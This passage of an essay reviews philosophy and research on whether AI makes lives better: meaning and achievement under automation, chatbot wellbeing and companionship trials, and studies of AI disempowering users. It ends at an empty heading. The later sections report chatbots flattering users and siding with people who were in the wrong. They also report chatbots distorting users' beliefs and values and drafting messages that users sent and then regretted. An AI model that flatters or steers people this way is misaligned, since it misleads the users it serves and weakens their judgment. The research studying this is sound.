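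A virtual activity can still involve real skill. Someone who climbs a virtual Kilimanjaro has to plan, make decisions and take risks, just as on the real mountain, according to Oxford's blog Practical Ethics. But in Sharpe's terms, Danaher's solution preserves "process value", which comes from doing something, and gives up "product value", which comes from the result. Building a sandcastle has only process value, while baking a loaf of bread has both. If every kitchen had a machine that produced any dish on request, baking would have only process value too.

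In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the American philosopher Susan Wolf argues that life has meaning when people love something worthy of love and engage with it actively. Many hobbies fail this standard. She doubts that someone who does crosswords all day has a meaningful life, however much he enjoys them. Mountaineering or chess may do better, since they demand excellence and have long traditions, but a whole society of game players should worry her more than it worries Danaher.

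Wolf's account is still less threatening to utopia than Metz's, because a project can be worthwhile even if somebody else would have carried it out. A surgeon who removes a tumour does something meaningful even when another surgeon was free to do it. But if the other surgeon were much better at the operation, the first surgeon would put the patient at risk by insisting on doing it. In deep utopia the AI is always the better surgeon, so people would have to give up projects on which someone else's safety depends. They could keep projects such as understanding mathematics or tending a garden, because nobody suffers if they do these badly.

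### Achievement when AI does the work

Meaning and achievement are closely connected, and present-day AI already affects achievement at work. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation leaves people with fewer successes that they can call their own. They think an achievement is greater, other things being equal, in so far as:

- its result is valuable;
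- the person played a significant part in producing it, and not merely through luck;
- it cost the person effort, time or strain;
- the person committed to it voluntarily.

By these standards, a lottery winner hasn't achieved her wealth, even though she bought the ticket. Bill Gates was lucky in his background, but he also spent years writing software and managing a business.

Suppose the lawyer tells the AI that she wants all her pupils to pass their algebra exam. It plans the lessons, teaches them and marks the homework, and they all pass. The result is as valuable as if she had taught them herself, and she chose the goal freely, but she contributed only a one-sentence request. Unlike the lottery winner, she didn't succeed by luck, since the AI would have achieved almost any reasonable goal she gave it. For the same reason, her skill made no difference to whether the pupils passed. She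 can be delighted for them, but she can't take credit for their success as their teacher.

Choosing a goal can itself be an achievement if choosing well is difficult. A film director may never touch a camera, but she makes hundreds of decisions that a worse director would get wrong. Mathematicians admire people who propose deep conjectures that others later prove. But a superintelligence would probably also direct better films and propose better conjectures. People would be most likely to keep this kind of achievement in decisions about their own lives, which Raz and Tasioulas think people have reason to make for themselves.

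Sven Nyholm, who holds a chair in the ethics of AI in Munich, returned to the subject in 2026 in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*. He told Tubali that AI is neither good nor bad for meaning in itself, because it can add meaning to people's lives by taking over tasks they find meaningless or reduce it by taking over tasks they find meaningful. He thinks a "meaning gap" is already opening because people hand over writing, composing and deciding without getting anything equivalent back. Many of his own philosophy students read AI summaries of demanding texts, although he assumes they came to university to learn to think.

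Nyholm illustrates the future of work with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Aja Huang, a DeepMind employee, placed the program's stones on the board. Nyholm says he didn't need to play well or understand the strategy, and nobody credited him with the victory. The example is slightly unfair to Huang, who had helped to create AlphaGo and was a strong amateur player. But almost anyone could have placed the stones, and Nyholm fears that more and more people will have jobs like that.

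In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography competition with an image he had made with AI. He declined the prize and suggested that people who make such images are at most "promptographers". Nyholm thinks he was right to separate the image from the skill. If you ask a chatbot for a poem and sign it, the poem may be excellent, but it isn't evidence of whether you can write.

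Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement on balance. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens achievement but finds the idea of a "gap" ambiguous. The weak claim is hard to deny, but the strong one is much less certain today, because a programmer who no longer writes routine code may use the time to build something harder. Under deep redundancy, however, the strong claim would be nearly true by definition for useful work, since the AI would also be better at whatever she turned to next. The strong claim wouldn't apply to games, because players can forbid the AI to take part.

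### Chess after the engines

Chess shows that people can keep caring about an activity long after machines have surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no human has been able to match the best programs for many years. Yet Nautilus reports that more people play than ever, that in-person tournaments have grown, and that Chess.com has passed 150 million members. Grandmasters now train with the programs. Nautilus compares chess with the marathon, where crowds admired Sabastian Sawe for running the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds even though a car could have covered the distance faster.

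The membership figure shows that engines didn't destroy interest in chess, but not that chess gives those players' lives meaning. It also overstates how many people still play, because it counts everyone who has opened an account, including many who have since stopped. The figure rose sharply after 2020, when lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in new players.

Lee Sedol, by contrast, retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, he would not be at the top. For him, the point had been to be better than anyone or anything else. An ordinary club player never had that hope, so she lost nothing when the machines overtook her. Deep redundancy might therefore be most painful for the people who are now best at something.

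Chess was also a game long before computers could play it, so chess engines took away no practical purpose. Mechanical watches are a closer comparison because people once relied on them to tell the time. In the 1970s, cheap and far more accurate quartz watches devastated the Swiss industry. It recovered by making intricate luxury watches that show off the watchmaker's skill. The craft survived with far fewer workers, and customers paid for it with money mostly earned by useful work.

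Chess players also have other sources of purpose. A nurse who plays in the evenings doesn't need chess to give her a purpose, because caring for patients already does. Her love of the game is therefore little evidence about whether chess alone would be enough. Her enjoyment also depends on everyone agreeing not to use chess engines. In correspondence chess, where the rules usually allow players to consult engines, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

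### Leaving some problems unsolved

Suits and Danaher assume that machines will do everything useful, but a benevolent AI might choose not to. Yudkowsky suggested this in essays from 2008 and 2009 on Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make a very good future enjoyable to live in. He thought a good future should replace tedious work with better challenges, which would grow as people became more capable. He criticised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior Minds make the important decisions and people become minor characters. He preferred a superintelligence that wasn't a person and stayed in the background while people solved problems themselves. This fits his earlier expectation that coherent extrapolated volition would produce a few background rules.

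Parents already do something similar when they let a child finish her own jigsaw. They could finish it in a minute, but because they hold back, whether it gets finished depends on her. It is hard to decide when holding back is right. If the AI could cure a fatal childhood disease, nobody could justify letting children die so that biologists had something to discover. The more a problem harms people, the harder it is to justify leaving it for them to solve, so the problems that remained would tend to be those that mattered least.

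Scientific questions with no practical use may be an exception, because nobody suffers if the AI withholds a theorem. Bostrom told Bi that ignorance might become scarce, and that people could save some mysteries like bottles of champagne. A mathematician might feel foolish working for ten years on something the AI already knew. But Nautilus points out that early Western scientists believed God knew the answers to their questions and weren't discouraged.

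People could also accept risks that affect only themselves. Alexander's favourite idea in Bostrom's book is a zone where utopia doesn't apply. Someone could climb Everest there knowing that no machine would rescue her. But she might fall into a crevasse and shout that she had changed her mind. If the AI rescued her, the danger would never have been real, but otherwise it would be letting her die for a decision she now regretted. Alexander suggests that the rules for such zones would give people something to argue about, and that politics might be another source of meaning. This would work only if people still governed themselves.

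### Being of use to others

Many people find the idea of living without needing to work shameful. On a New York Times podcast, Bostrom pointed to children and healthy retired people, who live well without working. The AI Philosopher, a personal blog, replies that children will do their share later and retired people have already done theirs, but people in Bostrom's utopia would be freeloaders all their lives. It also suggests that people may exist to provide value to others and that they cherish only what they have earned.

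The charge of freeloading holds only if somebody else has to do the work. A student who never washes up is unfair to his housemates if they have to wash his plates, but not if a dishwasher does it. The lawyer's life in utopia would be unfair only if the machines could suffer from their work or had a claim to its rewards. People also already cherish things they never earned, such as a parent's love or good eyesight.

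The objection is more persuasive as a claim about what people need than as one about what they owe. Agatonović (2025) notes in a paper on Bostrom's book that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. Someone who teaches, nurses or mends roofs can see what her abilities are for in how they help other people. The wedding speech and the Sunday visits would still be useful to people who love the lawyer, but she could no longer be useful to strangers. If she had no close family, the ties Bostrom describes would offer her little.

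Research on unemployed people gives some idea of how much this would matter. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had no work. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many men could hardly say how they had spent the morning. However, they were also very poor and did not know when their situation would end, so their apathy may have come more from poverty and fear than from idleness.

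Shame also seems to be part of why unemployment harms people. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no more to do than before. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any longer. If that explains the improvement, people might bear unemployment much better in a society where everyone was unemployed.

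Retirement can even increase people's sense of purpose. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) found this among Americans who retired, mostly among those who had left jobs they disliked. The lawyer would have been one of them if she had retired from the tax firm, but she might lose a great deal by retiring from teaching.

Inherited wealth is hard to study because heirs differ from other people in many ways besides their money. Lotteries allow a fairer comparison because they distribute money by chance. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But satisfaction isn't the same as purpose, and most lottery winners keep working.

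These findings should reassure people who fear shallow redundancy, at least if everyone has enough money. They are much weaker evidence about deep redundancy, because everyone in these studies lived among people who needed help. A retired teacher can look after her grandchildren while their parents are at work, drive a neighbour to hospital or teach an adult to read, but in Bostrom's utopia a machine would do all of this better.

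## Whether talking to AI makes people's lives better

In July 2025, 2,302 adults in Britain each spent 20 minutes talking to a chatbot. Some asked about their careers, as the lawyer did, and had two or three weeks to act on the advice before researchers asked how they were. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran the trial, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and report the results in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The chatbot was far from superintelligent, but few other studies have followed a representative sample of people in their ordinary lives after a conversation with an AI.

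### Advice on health, careers and relationships

Each participant chose a topic from health, careers and relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups that each talked to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. In eight groups, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen topic. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete suggestions, and whether the chatbot had the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies or interests. Participants answered questions about their wellbeing before the conversation, straight afterwards and at a follow-up, and about 95 per cent returned for the follow-up.

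Of the people who received personal advice, 75.6 per cent said at follow-up that they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies. When the chatbot had access to personal details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People weren't noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher, and over 60 per cent followed even the highest-stakes advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers.

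Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining answers to 90 questions on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one, so the gap was small. The figure is a difference between two groups, and the researchers say that both kinds of conversation gave people a temporary lift, although they sometimes describe the result as advice making people feel worse. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing a failing marriage will probably feel less cheerful than someone who has discussed a hobby, however good the advice.

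By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.07 below the control group to 0.04 above it, so any lasting advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny.

Personalisation helped a little. At follow-up, people whose chatbot had their details scored 0.05 higher than people whose chatbot didn't. But they did no better than the hobby group, so Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably offset some of the downside of discussing a problem rather than adding a real benefit. The lawyer's AI had read her diaries and letters, far more than GPT-4o was given, so the trial can't show what effect that much knowledge would have.

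People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. The difference therefore isn't evidence that the advice itself helped, because people who are ready to change something are more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better two weeks later. In every group, including the control, about 6 to 8 per cent of people became clearly more depressed or anxious, so there is no reason to blame the advice for that.

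Two of the researchers had ties to Limbic AI, whose staff have tested generative AI in therapy (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*). The company would presumably have preferred a better result.

### How good the advice was

The advice may have been poor, which could explain the disappointing result. Luettgau and colleagues judged only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a second model had blocked those before anyone saw them, but that doesn't show the rest were useful.

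Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people who give advice for a living, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to judge replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Without knowing who had written each reply, the judges ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above those that forum members had voted best, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues call the judges experts but admit that the word may not strictly apply. The judges also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, on which GPT-5 did slightly better. A generally more capable model may therefore not give advice that people rate more highly.

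Ratings also depend on whom people wanted to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another person. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their answer. Only participants who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. The human listeners were other participants, so the experiments don't show how an AI compares with a friend.

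Kumar's judges never learned whether the person who posted on Reddit became more disciplined. People often know what they should do, and hearing it again from a polite, articulate machine may not help them do it. The UK trial could also have missed real improvements. Advice that cured someone's insomnia would directly change only a few of the 90 answers. A person who resigned on the chatbot's advice might still have been working her notice period at the follow-up, and been more worried than before.

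### Happiness straight after a conversation

Results look better when researchers question people soon after they talk to an AI. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics, which included gratitude, guilt and depression. Afterwards, each person answered one question, "How happy are you right now?", on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot group reported being happier after nine of the twelve topics. The reported statistics imply an overall difference of about half a standard deviation, which is large for five minutes of conversation.

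The advantage was greatest on unhappy topics. The chatbot echoed people's mood but was more positive than they were in about 90 per cent of cases, and people who began by describing guilt or hurt feelings gradually adopted its tone. They ended up happier when their later messages were more positive than their first one. On pleasant topics, people's tone became slightly less positive as the conversation went on.

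This finding doesn't contradict the UK trial, in which talking about problems left people less cheerful than talking about hobbies. The two studies made different comparisons. Discussing guilt with a chatbot may be better than writing about it by yourself, but less enjoyable than discussing a hobby like chess.

The journal was also a weak comparison. People wrote for about a minute on each topic and produced about twelve words, barely enough to say what went wrong, let alone come to terms with it. So Heffner and colleagues may have measured how well a chatbot relieves a low mood that the task had just caused. They did not follow up with participants later. Three of the seven researchers worked for Google DeepMind, which develops chatbots.

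### Apps designed to improve wellbeing

GPT-4o is a general assistant, but developers have also built chatbots specifically to help people feel or function better. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as walking outdoors or complimenting someone. One group got the app for six weeks, while the other went on a waiting list.

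By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, by 0.33 standard deviations, up from 0.23 in the fourth week. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. Their scores for mindfulness and flourishing held steady while those of the waiting group fell. But the app made no significant difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest this is because few of the students were ill to begin with.

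Most of these benefits were small and statistically fragile. For the main outcomes that improved, the p-values for the difference in trend were between about 0.02 and 0.05. With a dozen outcomes, the strictest correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.004. The consistent direction of the results counts in the app's favour, but students on a waiting list know they are missing something, and students with a new app may feel they ought to report progress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The three who ran the trial at the colleges declared no conflicts of interest.

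In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned people to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to no chatbot, and followed 147 of them for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups did better than the group with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot significantly improved wellbeing or anxiety. ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure, although with about 50 people in each group the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through a wellbeing app whose parent company also owns ChatMind, so many participants probably already liked the idea of getting help from an app.

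Chatbots built for one narrow task have produced some of the more encouraging results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which a single session designed to change how people thought about their breakup reduced their distress compared with filling in questionnaires alone. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to question gloomy thoughts and become more active. Depression symptoms consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed.

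Some evaluations can't show whether the AI caused any improvement. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tracked users of a mental health chatbot called Ash for four weeks, with no comparison group. As in the Loving AI experiments, any improvement could have come from the passage of time, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have recovered a little anyway. Three of the four researchers also had ties to the company behind Ash.

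### Companionship and loneliness

The lawyer, alone in a new town, might want company more than advice. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could provide it. For two weeks, 296 students in their first term at university either texted another first-year student, talked to a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Students who texted a person became about 9 per cent less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while the chatbot helped no more than the journal. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li says the team had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the student.

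The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people don't feel known by a chatbot the way they do by a person. That may explain the result, but so may the possibility of meeting a fellow student in person. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pairing students with people in another country whom they would never meet. The result is also little evidence about people such as housebound widowers, who may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot.

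*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial that staff of the UK AI Security Institute also worked on. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

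At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this advantage had fallen to four points, but people who talked to the warm versions became more attached to them, felt sadder when conversations ended, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, and about 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI instead of political ones with a cold AI, one more person developed the pattern. Attachment was strongest to a moderately warm version, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of warmth.

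The researchers detected no improvement in anyone's health from any of this. Warm and cold versions of the AI had the same effect on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and nearly the same effect on loneliness. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who discussed personal matters ended up about as well as that group, while those who discussed politics seemed slightly better off. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that people who discussed personal matters may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

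The evidence on heavy use is mostly correlational. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who used it for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for how they had started. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone whose friends had stopped calling would have had more time and more reason to talk to a chatbot. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season might explain either change. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI.

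Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, apparently the same one, and found that daily conversations made people more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI and less inclined to do so with a human. This happened only when the conversations became personal. In their shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one again, including those who had originally asked for a person. If that pattern lasts, someone who turns to a chatbot because her sister is busy may later choose it even when her sister is available.

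The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers the most committed users. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained closely involved with chatbots spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two links suggests that someone one standard deviation more involved than average would have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people. The study measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so isolation may have led to the chatbot use rather than the other way round.

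A July 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that dependence on AI companions and loss of human contact are documented for some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much harm these effects cause across a population.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the chatbot with. GPT-4o was the main model in both the UK trial and the ChatGPT group of Kuta's trial. In Kuta's trial, it reduced depression scores compared with people on a waiting list, who had no chatbot. In the UK trial, personal advice from it was no better for wellbeing than talking to it about a hobby. The trials differed in other ways too, since Kuta's participants had volunteered for nine conversations and the UK participants had only one. Comparing an app with a waiting list tests whether it is better than nothing, which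 is what someone deciding whether to download it needs to know. The hobby comparison tests whether advice adds anything to pleasant conversation. That is more relevant to the case for a wise adviser, which depends on the advice being right.

The timing of measurement also matters. Moods improved within minutes in Heffner's study, but the improvement in the UK trial had disappeared two or three weeks later. The benefits of Flourish grew between the fourth and sixth weeks, while students still had the app. The trial didn't measure whether the benefits lasted after students stopped using it.

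It is less clear whether purpose-built systems work better. Kuta and colleagues found no difference, and the Flourish trial used only a waiting list for comparison. Flourish's design may matter more than its specialised knowledge. Sunnie keeps conversations short and then sends students to do something, often with other people, whereas a companion app offers more conversation. This explanation would fit Li's finding that human contact reduced loneliness and a chatbot did not, but confirming it would require a trial comparing Flourish with and without its social activities.

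### Feeling better and living better

Almost every result so far rests on what people said about themselves. This is a reasonable way to measure moods, but it is less reliable when an intervention may change how people judge their lives. Suppose the lawyer talks every night to an AI that never interrupts, and a year later she rates her friendships 6 out of 10 instead of 8. Her rating alone wouldn't show whether her friends had become less attentive or she was now comparing them with the AI.

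Even an accurate self-report may measure the wrong thing. The lawyer sleeps badly in her first November as a teacher, worries about a difficult class and would score low on most of the scales in these trials. A hedonist would count that as a real harm, to be weighed against any later pleasure. A perfectionist might say she is already living better than she did at the firm, because she is learning to do something difficult and worthwhile. The trials hardly test that claim. Flourish's makers did ask about meaning and engagement, but only by questionnaire and over six weeks.

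Researchers can record what people do as well as what they say. At the end of Kirk's trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. A trial of career advice could record whether people were still in the new job after two years and ask their families how they had changed. These measures also need interpretation, since a person may stay in a job because she loves it or because she can't afford to leave.

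### What carries over to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would know more than GPT-4o and could keep advising someone for years. If three quarters of people say they followed a chatbot's advice after a 20-minute conversation, at least as many would probably follow an adviser with a long record of being right. The lack of benefit is much weaker evidence about the future. GPT-4o may have told people little they didn't already know, while a superintelligence might notice the early signs of an illness or find the one school where the lawyer would thrive. Most of the benefit to her would still take more than three weeks to appear.

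The findings on companionship may carry over better to superintelligent AI, because people's free time is limited however capable the AI is, and a more perceptive companion could take up more of it. A benevolent one would presumably encourage people to see their friends, as Sunnie does, but these trials don't show that people would do so if the AI were better company.

Conversation may also be the least important way a superintelligence could improve lives. If it discovered a cure for arthritis, the lawyer's mother could dress herself again without having spoken to it. A trial comparing people who talked to the AI with people who didn't would not detect this benefit, because both groups would get the cure. It would also miss harms that both groups share, such as everyone in a town finding it harder to get hold of a friend. To measure these effects, researchers would have to compare places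 or periods with and without the technology, which gives weaker evidence about causes than a randomised trial.

The gains could still be much larger than any in these studies. The Swedish lottery winners' extra satisfaction lasted for years, while the benefit of a conversation with GPT-4o disappeared within weeks. For someone who is poor or in pain, money or a cure would probably do far more good than advice.

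## Whether AI advice weakens judgment and agency

Taking an AI's advice can weaken people's judgment without making them feel worse. Most people in the UK trial said they had followed the AI's advice, but a wellbeing score can't show whether they would have decided better alone. Researchers have since looked for damage to judgment in real conversations and run experiments on people an AI had flattered or helped.

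### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Wealth and freedom don't determine this, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, while a deceived millionaire is not.

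Their example is a man deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the site is poor scrubland when endangered species live there. Or he might know the facts but come under pressure during the conversation to rank economic needs above the forest, which isn't his real view. Or he might value the forest but run short of time and ask the AI to write his comment to the planners, which then misstates his view. He would be just as disempowered if the AI persuaded him that poor scrubland was full of rare birds.

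Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, as disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see her situation accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on it. They treat deference the same way. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose to defer to others, but this disempowers them only if it leaves them with false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

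A wise adviser therefore fares better under this definition than under Mill's or Raz's views. If a superintelligence told the lawyer the truth and recommended only what fitted her values, she could follow it for twenty years without becoming situationally disempowered, even if she got little practice in deciding. Sharma and colleagues come closer to Mill and Raz when they insist that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own values risks disempowering people even if its advice is meant to help.

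### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for these problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, rather than confirmed harm.

A small Claude model first discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as most requests for help with computer code. That left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. On values, for instance, a user who occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right would rate as mild, and one who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance as severe. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Anthropic reports these rates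 for severe potential:

| What the AI could distort | Rate of severe potential | Common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms what the user already suspects, often about another person's thoughts |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | The AI passes judgment on somebody's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | The AI writes a complete message, which the user seems to send unchanged |

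Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Software made up around 40 per cent of all conversations. At the rate found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

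These figures are rougher than they look. The team checked Opus against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is easy to reach, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus raises a false alarm for something so rare. If it wrongly rated one in 150 of the 110,000 conversations as severe for beliefs, those errors would be nearly two thirds of the severe cases it reported. The study could also have missed cases, since the first filter threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that deserved a closer look.

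Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own models to judge the conversations. Two of the four researchers list Anthropic as their affiliation. The team published its rating instructions, so other companies can apply them to other chatbots, but outsiders can't check the conversations in this study.

To look further back, the team used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. From late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Conversations on personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI. Or,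 as the models improved, people may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of what they rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

### Approval now, regret later

For all three types of distortion, users in the same data gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. But they approved less often than average when a conversation contained signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative messages the AI had written, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, however, went on approving.

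The study didn't follow the same users from one rating to the next, so it doesn't quite show that people like such advice at first and regret it later. The finding about regret is also partly circular, because the team recognised distorted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who are complaining about advice will naturally rate it badly. The evidence on value judgments is weaker still, since the researchers found no clear example on which to test their method.

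Developers commonly train a chatbot by building a "preference model" that predicts which answers people will like, then rewarding the chatbot for answers that score well. The chatbot could therefore learn to give more of the advice that people like at first but later regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured disempowering replies. They had Claude write prompts that invited such replies and kept the 360 that worked best. They then generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. A model that favoured disempowering replies should have chosen more of them as the sets grew, but the proportion hardly changed. The model favoured these replies less than users did, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, but it didn't steer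 the chatbot away from them either.

Developers could ask for ratings later. If the lawyer rated the AI's advice in June instead of on the bad evening in November when she asked for it, her rating would reflect how things turned out. Later ratings would reveal which messages people regretted sending, but not the false beliefs they still held or any change the AI had made to the standards by which they judged it.

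### Experiments with flattering AI

The Claude study can't show that the AI caused any of these problems, because someone who already believes in a plot against him may keep talking to a chatbot until it agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection with experiments.

They first tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

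Next, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply. The flattering reply raised their sense of being right by 1.6 to 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.0 to 1.3. In letters to the other person, half of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

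Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, and some described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves more than they otherwise would have. In the conversations about real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been justified in feeling surer. The team also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later did it.

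### Three weeks of being agreed with

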